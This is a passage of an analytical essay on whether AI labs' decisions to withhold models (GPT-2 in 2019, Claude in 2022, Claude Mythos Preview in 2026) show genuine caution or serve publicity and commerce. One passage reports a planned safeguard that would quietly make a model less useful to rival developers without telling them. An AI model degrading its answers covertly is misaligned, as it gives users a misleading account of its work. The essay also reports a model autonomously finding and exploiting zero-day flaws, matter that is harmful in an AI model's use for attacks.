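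Howard also estimated how much time OpenAI had gained by withholding the model. Its previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so training a copy in the same time would take about 80. Renting them would have cost roughly $50,000 at the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, which would give people some time to prepare. But a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford one, while small organisations could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

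Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, carefully examined the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he noted that OpenAI was seeking press coverage, since it had given journalists access to the model, and that coverage probably brought a non-profit more donations. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI mainly wanted money and influence. Lowe believed it was sincere because he knew many of the people involved, but most observers did not know them.

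Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not confident people would use the model for more good than harm. They said it was considering giving access to vetted researchers. It gave them access in May, which partly answered Gardner's complaint. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave another reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

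Clark's argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, because a rehearsal can be useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. But a rehearsal is weaker evidence of caution, because a company that practises restraint on a model it thinks is probably safe has not shown that it would hold back a dangerous one when much more money is at stake.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in OpenAI's February announcement of GPT-2, although people often remember OpenAI describing the model that way. Headline writers popularised the idea. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so many stories appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blamed journalists for putting claims in their headlines that their own articles did not support, and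 blamed OpenAI for confusing them with an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general.

OpenAI answered that it had never meant to claim it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It was not sure the model was safe, and it was mainly concerned about text generators as a class. That claim is much weaker than the one in the headlines, and harder to refute. If OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was dangerous, the absence of visible harm by November would have counted heavily against that claim. But a company that is unsure can reasonably wait and then find nothing wrong, just as a doctor can reasonably order a test that comes back clear.

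### Two students and $50,000

In late August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. To imitate OpenAI's unpublished training data, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it through a research programme. They reported scores close to OpenAI's on most standard tests of how well a model predicts text.

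They said they published their copy because so many people could copy GPT-2 that one more would make little difference, and because models of this kind were the best available tools for spotting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI was slowing work on countermeasures more than it was slowing copying.

Later events gave Cohen's argument some support. OpenAI built its November detector on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* lists RoBERTa among the models the students' dataset helped develop, so OpenAI apparently benefited from an attempt to get around its decision.

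The students were not the only ones to reproduce GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking to the company and to other researchers. OpenAI persuaded some people to wait but not everyone, and one group was enough to make the model public.

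The staged release may even have encouraged people to copy GPT-2. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) suspected that fewer people would have reproduced the model if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Nobody can test this, but it fits both Leahy and the Brown students, who said they were copying the model because OpenAI had not released it.

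OpenAI's decision kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Well-funded groups could have trained their own during that time, so the delay mainly protected the public from amateurs with little money.

A delay is also weaker evidence of caution when a model is easy to copy. If a copy will soon appear anyway, the delay prevents less harm, so even a cautious developer will give up less for it. In the earlier example without publicity, cutting the harm avoided from 60 to 10 would shrink the range of sacrifices that only a cautious developer would make from 50–110 to 50–60. After the Brown students published their model, OpenAI prevented very little harm by continuing to withhold its own, and gave up very little by doing so. Its final months of waiting show that it would follow a plan, but they are little evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

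### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI lost no sales by holding GPT-2 back. It had no product based on the model, and it did not offer outside developers a service for building on its models until June 2020, according to OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*. AI researchers normally gave such models away, so by withholding GPT-2, OpenAI mainly gave up the goodwill and credit that a full release would have earned from other researchers.

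Clark recalls that the decision was "extremely unpopular". People saw it as odd marketing for a trinket, as a betrayal of academic norms and of the "open" in OpenAI's name, or as the work of young people who did not understand the world they were making claims about. This mattered because OpenAI recruited from a small group of specialists and had reason to care what they thought of it.

OpenAI also gained a great deal of attention. MIT Technology Review wrote that the episode had "catapulted" it into the public eye. The February announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, so some of the attention may have helped with recruitment, and the approval of people in AI policy was valuable because OpenAI wanted to influence governments. In terms of the earlier game, *L* was small and *P* was large, and under those conditions an indifferent developer may withhold too. OpenAI may also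 have expected less hostility than it got, and hostility it did not foresee is weak evidence of what it was willing to accept.

OpenAI's conduct after February is somewhat better evidence of caution. It had already had most of the publicity by then, yet it recruited four research partners, wrote a sharing agreement, built a detector and published both worrying and reassuring results about the model. A company that wanted only headlines could have skipped much of this. But it could not easily have released the full model in March without admitting that the alarm had been exaggerated, so even a cynical company might have continued the staged release for a few months.

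OpenAI also kept some things back after it released the full GPT-2 model. Gokaslan told Brown University in 2023 that OpenAI had never released the training data or training code. Fear of misuse can hardly explain that, since anybody could already download the model. OpenAI may have had legal reasons or wanted to keep an advantage over competitors, so safety was probably not the only reason for what it withheld in February.

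The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI was cautious. The company probably meant what it said, and Lowe, who knew the people involved, thought so. But an organisation that cared only about its reputation could have done much the same while giving up little.

### How the people involved judged it later

In 2024, Clark, who was by then at Anthropic, criticized his own predictions about GPT-2. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to make money online. The team had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, but abuse spread once simple interfaces let anyone use the technology. Clark also thought OpenAI should have run more experiments before making its claims. For example,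 it had tested how people reacted to fake news articles but had done nothing comparable for impersonation.

He also doubted that anyone could have controlled the technology for long. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, to be on the safe side, and at no more than $500 in 2024. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, calculated that OpenAI's original training run had cost about $43,000 and that he could now train a better model for $73. If a dangerous capability becomes cheaper at that rate, withholding one model does little more than delay access to it, and the value of withholding depends on how people use that time.

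In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AI to become powerful in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated early systems such as GPT-2 "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". By then it expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them.

Brundage, who had since left the company, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was the same gradual approach it now claimed to have discovered. Many security experts had thanked it at the time. Brundage feared that the new account would make people demand overwhelming proof of danger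 before delaying anything. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that people will draw the wrong lesson if they remember only that OpenAI looked silly and don't work out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

The February announcement supports Brundage on the facts. In it, OpenAI wrote about fake news, spam and impersonation, and did not mention a sudden leap to human-level AI. But for judging OpenAI's character, the disagreement matters more than who was right. By 2025 the company was presenting its best-known act of restraint as a product of outdated thinking, so the act had become a poor guide to what the company would do next.

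OpenAI credited seven authors with the February announcement, and at least four of them, Dario Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever, later left the company. Any caution behind the GPT-2 release may have been theirs more than OpenAI's. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, where he had to decide in 2022 whether to release Claude.

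## What is known about Anthropic's decision not to launch Claude in 2022?

Amodei and six other senior employees resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot, Claude, and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, which set off a rush of investment in AI, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. Claude could have been a commercial product, so Anthropic may have given up far more by delaying it than OpenAI did by delaying GPT-2. But outsiders can check much less of Anthropic's story, because nearly all the testimony comes from the company itself.

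### What Anthropic's people have said

The earliest known account of the decision appears to be Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long strategy statement posted on 8 March. In one short passage, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It wrote that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. The passage didn't mention an arms race, but it came just after an explanation that Anthropic published little of its work on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

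*Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Perrigo's 2024 *TIME* profile, gives a fuller account. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude. Amodei knew that a launch could bring the company fame and money, but he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing the model internally. He also wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. ChatGPT appeared about three months later. Perrigo spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, but the main sources all worked for Anthropic.

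Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said in 2025 that friends and family had used an early version of Claude through Slack. If he is right, Claude already worked well enough in 2022 for people outside the company to use it.

In a February 2026 podcast interview, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive". According to NDTV, he feared that an arms race would leave too little time to build AI systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to release its own model. He thought the world had probably "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He had sounded less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

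These accounts differ on whether the model was ready in spring or summer. Both dates could be right, since developers keep refining a model after its initial training. The stated reasons are also compatible, although the emphasis has moved from safety research to concern about an arms race.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic told the story only after ChatGPT had succeeded, when a company that had simply been slow would have had a motive to describe its lateness as restraint. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the early model, since it released a finished product less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic held the early model back for safety reasons. Emails or meeting notes from the summer of 2022 might settle the question, but Anthropic does not seem to have published any.

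### How much earlier could Claude have appeared?

How much Anthropic gave up by holding Claude back depends on when it could have launched, which may have been well after it finished training the model. A public launch requires an interface, content filters and servers that can handle many users at once, and Anthropic had never run a public product.

Anthropic's later timetable gives a rough idea of how long this work took. By Amodei's account, the reason for waiting disappeared when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Claude launched in mid-March 2023, about three and a half months later. Applying this timetable to 2022 means assuming that preparations would have taken just as long, with "spring" taken as the end of May and "summer" as the end of August.

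| Claude finished | If Anthropic could launch at once | If it needed 3.5 months to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2022 | 6 months before ChatGPT | about 2.5 months before ChatGPT |
| End of August 2022 | 3 months before ChatGPT | about 2 weeks after ChatGPT |

If Claude was finished in late August and needed the full three and a half months of preparation, Anthropic lost very little by waiting, because OpenAI would have launched first anyway. On the other assumptions, Anthropic could have had the market to itself for a season or longer. The estimate is crude because Anthropic may have started preparing before November, which would mean the work took longer than three and a half months, or may not have hurried in early 2023, which would mean it could have launched sooner.

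Anthropic could have profited from Claude in 2022 without millions of users. If it had opened the model to a few thousand people or just published a demonstration, investors would probably have noticed. The company may not have been ready to serve Claude at scale, and no public figures show how much computing power it could have spared for customers that year, but it gave up that attention either way.

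Perrigo writes, with hindsight, that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but the strength of the signal depends on the loss Amodei expected when he decided. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* reports that OpenAI had meant the launch of ChatGPT to be fairly inconspicuous, so even OpenAI did not foresee the demand. If, to use invented figures, Amodei gave an early launch a 5 per cent chance of earning $10 billion and otherwise expected it to earn nothing, the expected loss from waiting would have been $500 million, a twentieth of what Anthropic might later feel it had lost. That would still have been an enormous sum for a company with 50 employees, and it equals the amount that the cryptocurrency firm FTX invested in Anthropic.

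### CSET's verdict

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, contains the best-known reading of the decision as a signal. It compares two companies that had gone beyond public statements to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the tests it had gone through, and Anthropic had delayed the release of Claude.

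Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that researchers had received OpenAI's system card well but that it had mostly failed as a signal because people remembered the launch of ChatGPT more. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier without such detailed safety testing, had alarmed competitors and led some of them to rush their own products past internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had waited until another company released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They concluded that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by accepting possible revenue losses.

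"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper, classed the revenue Anthropic might lose by holding Claude back as an installment cost, meaning one that the sender of a signal bears later and cannot offset over time. The paper described Anthropic's motive as promoting good industry norms, not recovering the lost revenue through a larger market share.

The timing fits the label, but Anthropic may have been able to offset the losses. Perrigo reports that many people who worked on AI safety found Amodei more credible than other chief executives because he had withheld Claude. Anthropic had mostly kept this reputation by mid-2024, when it had raised more than $7 billion and employed about 500 people. Its executives said that its reputation for safety, talented staff and proprietary algorithms were among the reasons they were confident it could stay independent. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's "essential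 bet" was that safer technology would make more money.

Fortune credits Anthropic's emphasis on trust and caution with helping it win business from large companies, although the same emphasis has brought it into conflict with officials in the Trump administration. Its reputation for caution may also have helped with recruitment. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very advanced AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

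It is unclear how much of Anthropic's reputation for caution comes from the 2022 decision, because the company also published safety research, adopted a policy of not releasing models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, and gave a trust with no shares in the company the power to appoint some of its directors. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the company's actions are understandable but that its justifications for them set it apart, and that these justifications both give cynics their case against Anthropic and account for much of its appeal.

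Even so, a reputation that brings in business does not quite make Anthropic's loss a reducible cost, meaning one that a sender recovers by doing what it said it would do. Customers and investors will reward any company they believe is cautious, including one that has fooled them. In the earlier game, this reward is *B*, the value of being trusted, and it makes imitation more attractive. The safety research that Anthropic did with Claude during the delay comes close to making the loss reducible, because a company that cares about safety gets more value from such research than one that doesn't.

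Withholding a model can still signal caution when *B* is large. In the earlier example with no publicity, a delay cost 100 and trust was worth 50, so only cautious developers withheld. If trust is worth 120 instead, some indifferent developers will also withhold, and observers should be about 83 per cent sure, rather than certain, that a developer that withholds is cautious. So CSET's *Decoding Intentions* probably overstated how final Anthropic's loss was, but its conclusion could still hold. That depends more on whether Anthropic expected the reward in 2022, before anyone knew how much businesses would spend on AI.

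### Altman's objection to the report

Toner was a director at CSET and sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The report bearing her name compared OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told her that she should have brought her concerns to him, and that criticism from a board member carried particular weight while the company was dealing with the US Federal Trade Commission.

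Altman then discussed Toner's removal with other directors. The Decoder relays a *New Yorker* account, based on a person familiar with the events, that he falsely told some directors that others favoured it, and that they found out when they compared notes. Altman reportedly admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and he regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner said in a 2024 interview that he had lied to other directors to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

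The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. The report was only part of the cause. Axios (2023) called it one source of tension between Altman and the board, and Toner said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him when he moved against her. Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought Altman wanted a temporary majority so that he could choose new directors, and used "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to get it.

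People who sided with Altman argued that a director who publicly rates a competitor above her own company should resign. Toner's defenders answered that the board existed to serve the non-profit's mission, and that OpenAI's primary duty under its charter was to humanity.

If Altman's stated worry about the regulator was sincere, he believed that officials might judge OpenAI against Anthropic's delay, so the delay had some value as a signal, at least to a rival. If Gwern is right, Altman's anger is not evidence of how seriously anyone took the comparison. Either way, the quarrel does not help establish why Anthropic withheld Claude. Toner's praise carries some weight because it did not help her own company, but she would not have seen Anthropic's private deliberations.

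Toner later expressed less confidence in voluntary restraint. In May 2024 she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This is consistent with the report, because a company may sincerely give up revenue once and still yield to profit incentives later.

### A decision that few people knew about

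CSET's paper was written more than a year after the decision. In the summer of 2022, the public, regulators and most customers had never heard of Claude, so they could not have learned anything about Anthropic from the decision. Amodei said in 2026 that the episode was public and "well documented", but the documents date from 2023 and later.

As in the earlier game, a secret decision that later becomes public can be better evidence of caution than an announced one. If Amodei expected the decision not to launch Claude to stay private, the most natural explanation for it is that he feared the consequences of a launch.

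That argument is weaker for Claude because Anthropic itself disclosed the decision, about a week before the launch, in a document meant to explain what kind of company it was. The decision may also have had an audience from the beginning among Anthropic's investors. Some of the company's earliest money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did. A cynical founder who depended on such investors could have withheld a chatbot to keep their support, without caring what the public thought.

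Keeping a chatbot private was not unusual in 2022. Amodei said that "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful such models were, and they had not launched one to the public either. When every company waits, the delay shows little about any one of them. If Anthropic's account is right, it differed in its reason for waiting, which a rival could not have observed.

### A rumour about ChatGPT's timing

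In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 statement, one participant suggested that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The participant gave this rumour a probability of about 30 per cent and named no source.

Mann's account makes a leak conceivable, since friends and family may have talked about what they had used. But OpenAI didn't need a leak to launch ChatGPT. According to CSET's paper, it built the chatbot on GPT-3.5, which its customers already used widely, and presented it as a modest research preview. Toner later said that OpenAI's board learned of the launch from Twitter. A company might behave this way because it was rushing to beat a competitor or because it thought the launch was unimportant.

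If the rumour were true, Anthropic's restraint would have done less good than Amodei believes, because building Claude would itself have sped up the race. Another participant in the discussion replied that a model rivals have only heard about speeds up a race less than one that has been publicly demonstrated, and that OpenAI was responsible for its own launch. That seems right about blame, but any estimate of the months gained by Anthropic's delay should subtract any months lost because Claude existed.

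A leak would also have let OpenAI observe Anthropic's caution and react to it. Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Askell and her co-authors showed with a formula that trust alone does not make a company careful in such a game. If Amodei's comparison is accurate, even perfect evidence of Anthropic's caution would not have persuaded OpenAI to wait. Amodei seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since he told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry's incentives until "there is no prisoner's dilemma".

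### Claude 3 and the promise that may not have existed

Claude and its successor, Claude 2, did not overtake OpenAI's best public model, GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. This surprised people who thought Anthropic had a policy of not leading on capability.

Several people said they had heard about Anthropic's release policy from Amodei. One writer on AI recalled a long conversation with him in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, while Anthropic was still withholding Claude. The writer understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for safety research but sell only second-best ones, and would wait for another company to raise the standard before catching up. Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly came away with the same impression.

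Some Anthropic employees reportedly answered that this had described the company's priorities for a time but had never been an explicit commitment. Other people doubted that Amodei could have promised this, because hardly any company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would keep such a promise. They suspected that a vague statement had come to sound like a promise as people repeated it. That is possible, but it does not explain very well why the writer and the two investors, who had all apparently dealt with Amodei, understood him the same way.

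Anthropic's published words are narrower than what these people remembered. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new ones. It didn't promise to stay behind its competitors. The commitments it planned to make concerned safety standards, which a model can meet while being the best in the world. Anthropic said it released the first Claude because the gap to public models was "smaller", which suggests that Claude may still have been slightly ahead.

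A company could have withheld Claude in 2022 and released Claude 3 in 2024 without becoming any less cautious. A launch in 2022 might have started a race, so waiting could have prevented much harm. By 2024 the race was under way, so waiting would have prevented less harm and had greater downsides. Amodei's description of the 2022 situation as a "one-time overhang" fits this explanation. But if the circumstances were so unusual, the decision is a poor guide to what Anthropic will do when a competitor is close behind.

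If Amodei let investors believe the alleged promise but did not intend to keep it, they should give less weight to his other assurances, including his account of why he withheld Claude. If he meant it and later changed his mind, Anthropic should have told the people who had relied on it. In either case, a private understanding did little to constrain the company. When Claude 3 came out, nobody could cite a written commitment that Anthropic had broken, so the company lost only the trust of those who felt misled.

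## Was the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 costly?

Anthropic disclosed its 2022 decision only afterwards, but it announced Claude Mythos Preview and the restriction together on 7 April 2026. By then its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, so it had far more to lose than in 2022. Critics soon argued that the company was losing very little, because it was short of computing power and the warnings were good advertising.

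### What Anthropic held back, and from whom

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure it would not damage the company's systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), tests then showed that the model could autonomously find and exploit *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. This skill can help defenders repair flaws but can also help attackers break in, so Anthropic decided to let defenders use the model first.

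Anthropic also wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. It judged catastrophic risks to be low overall, and thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though it was very uncertain about this. So the main reason for the restriction was hacking. Anthropic could lift the restriction whenever it liked.

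Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme through which partners got access to the model. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, at a price of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover this use and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

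A small group of users accessed Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day it was announced, according to Quartz (2026), and Anthropic said it had traced the breach to an outside supplier's systems.

By the end of April the restriction was also no longer entirely Anthropic's choice. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported that the company wanted to admit about 70 more organisations and that an administration official said the White House opposed this. The expansion would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic later announced an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company chose partners whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and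 that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a new model in the same class as Mythos Preview. It sold Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards, to everyone, and offered Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, to the existing partners. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

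| From (2026) | Version | Who could use it | What Anthropic held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff and some outside testers | The whole model, from everyone else |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, for cybersecurity only | The whole model, from the public |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone | Answers on hacking and on most of biology and chemistry |
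| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing partners | This version, from the public |

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too strict so it could launch sooner. The classifiers also block *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers.

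According to Stratechery, Anthropic also planned a more controversial safeguard, which would make Fable 5 less useful to people building rival language models without telling them when it was doing so. The company said it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After criticism, it agreed to pass these requests openly to the older model. Such a rule may reflect caution, but any company with competitors would also have a commercial reason to want it.

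The public therefore waited about two months for most of the model's capabilities, and still cannot use the hacking skills that led to the restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version that only vetted security teams and life scientists can use.

### Was the model dangerous?

Most of the claims about Mythos Preview's abilities came from Anthropic, which said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided an important outside check in April, when it ran the model on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

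An attacker can keep trying, so a 30 per cent success rate is more worrying than it sounds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.7*ⁿ*, which is 83 per cent for five attempts and 97 per cent for ten. But the 30 per cent figure comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. A real target might also notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

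AISI tested a somewhat different skill from the one Anthropic had stressed. A model can complete a long attack without being able to find web browser flaws that experts have missed for years. AISI's result makes Anthropic's general claim much easier to believe, but it doesn't confirm the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic claimed.

Other critics claimed that smaller models could find the same flaws. If so, attackers already had what they needed and the restriction prevented little harm. The claim is weaker if those models were shown the relevant passage of code, because recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, as an attacker must. A fair test would give each model the whole program without hints and count its false alarms.

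In June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended, and reminded readers that he had told them not to panic. But only about 50 organisations had been allowed to use the model in the meantime, so we would expect no disaster whether or not the danger was real.

Zvi's *Claude Mythos* contrasted Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's general precaution over GPT-2. Anthropic was worried specifically that anyone with a credit card could get working attacks on nearly all important software. The contrast is fair, because Anthropic had already seen its model produce such attacks.

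AISI's test is good evidence that *H*, the harm avoided in the earlier game, was not zero here. It doesn't show why Anthropic acted, since a company that cared only about its image would also prefer to withhold a model if a government tester could confirm its frightening abilities.

### The charge of marketing

Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo to staff that Anthropic had built its strategy on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. CNBC and The Verge reported the memo, according to crypto.news' *OpenAI internal memo attacks Anthropic*. Altman and Dresser compete with Anthropic for customers, so their opinion of its motives is worth little without evidence. Critics had said much the same about OpenAI in 2019.

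Marcus has no such product to sell. He noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warnings, and that the company then added some guardrails and put the model on sale just as businesses were starting to limit their spending on AI. The timing fits his suspicion, but Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its valuation would probably have risen without Mythos. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. Attention helps a company that is about to sell shares, but so does having its best product on the market.

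In April, Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes the Stratechery newsletter, compared Anthropic's habit of advertising its products through their dangers to the story of the boy who cried wolf, but noted that the wolf eventually came. He wrote in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that if Mythos Preview was not a major security threat, a later model would be, so he supported using Mythos Preview to repair software now. By June he had tried Fable 5 and found it extremely impressive. He could accept that the cautious roll-out was justified, though he still sympathised with the cynics. He thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their safety arguments and that their policies were also very good for business.

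If Thompson is right, the restriction could easily have been both caution and marketing, so asking which it was may be a mistake. It is still unclear whether the publicity alone would have been reason enough to restrict the release.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it did more than a company seeking only publicity would have needed to do. Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised it for publishing a detailed account of the model, briefing the government and helping companies patch their software, and called this a "public-spirited process". But Glasswing also gave some of the world's largest technology buyers access to Anthropic's best model at Anthropic's expense, which might have made sense as a sales strategy too.

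### The charge of scarce computing power

On the day of the announcement, the newsletter writer Ben Pouladian argued in *The Compute Confession* that Anthropic had built a model it could not afford to run and was using the safety argument to cover for a shortage of hardware (Pouladian, 2026). Leaked Anthropic material, which had revealed the model's existence in March, gave this some support because it reportedly described the model as very expensive to serve.

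Thompson made the argument more carefully in Stratechery. AI chips are so expensive that their owners keep them busy all the time, so the main drawback of serving one customer is being unable to serve another. He pointed out that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, and that offering Mythos on subscription plans, where customers pay a fixed fee however much they use, would have made the shortage much worse.

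A shortage of chips reduces the cost of withholding Mythos but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running an older Claude model and would earn $12 running Mythos. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, withholding Mythos costs Anthropic $12 an hour. If customers are queuing for the older model, the delay costs only $2 an hour, which is five-sixths less.

Thompson saw another commercial reason to keep the model from the public. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy its abilities, a practice known as distillation. These developers could not easily copy a model that only 50 vetted organisations could use, so the restriction would help Anthropic keep its prices up. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included a block on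 distillation.

OpenAI took up the computing argument that week in a note to its investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). It said that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had ended the year with 1.4. The note cited Thompson for the suggestion that a shortage had influenced the Mythos decision (Ghaffary, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*), so on that point OpenAI was repeating an outside analyst and not adding evidence. Its figures for Anthropic were also estimates by a competitor that wanted to justify its own heavy spending.

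There is better evidence for a shortage than OpenAI's note. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online as demand surged, and Kim complained that Claude often went down. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

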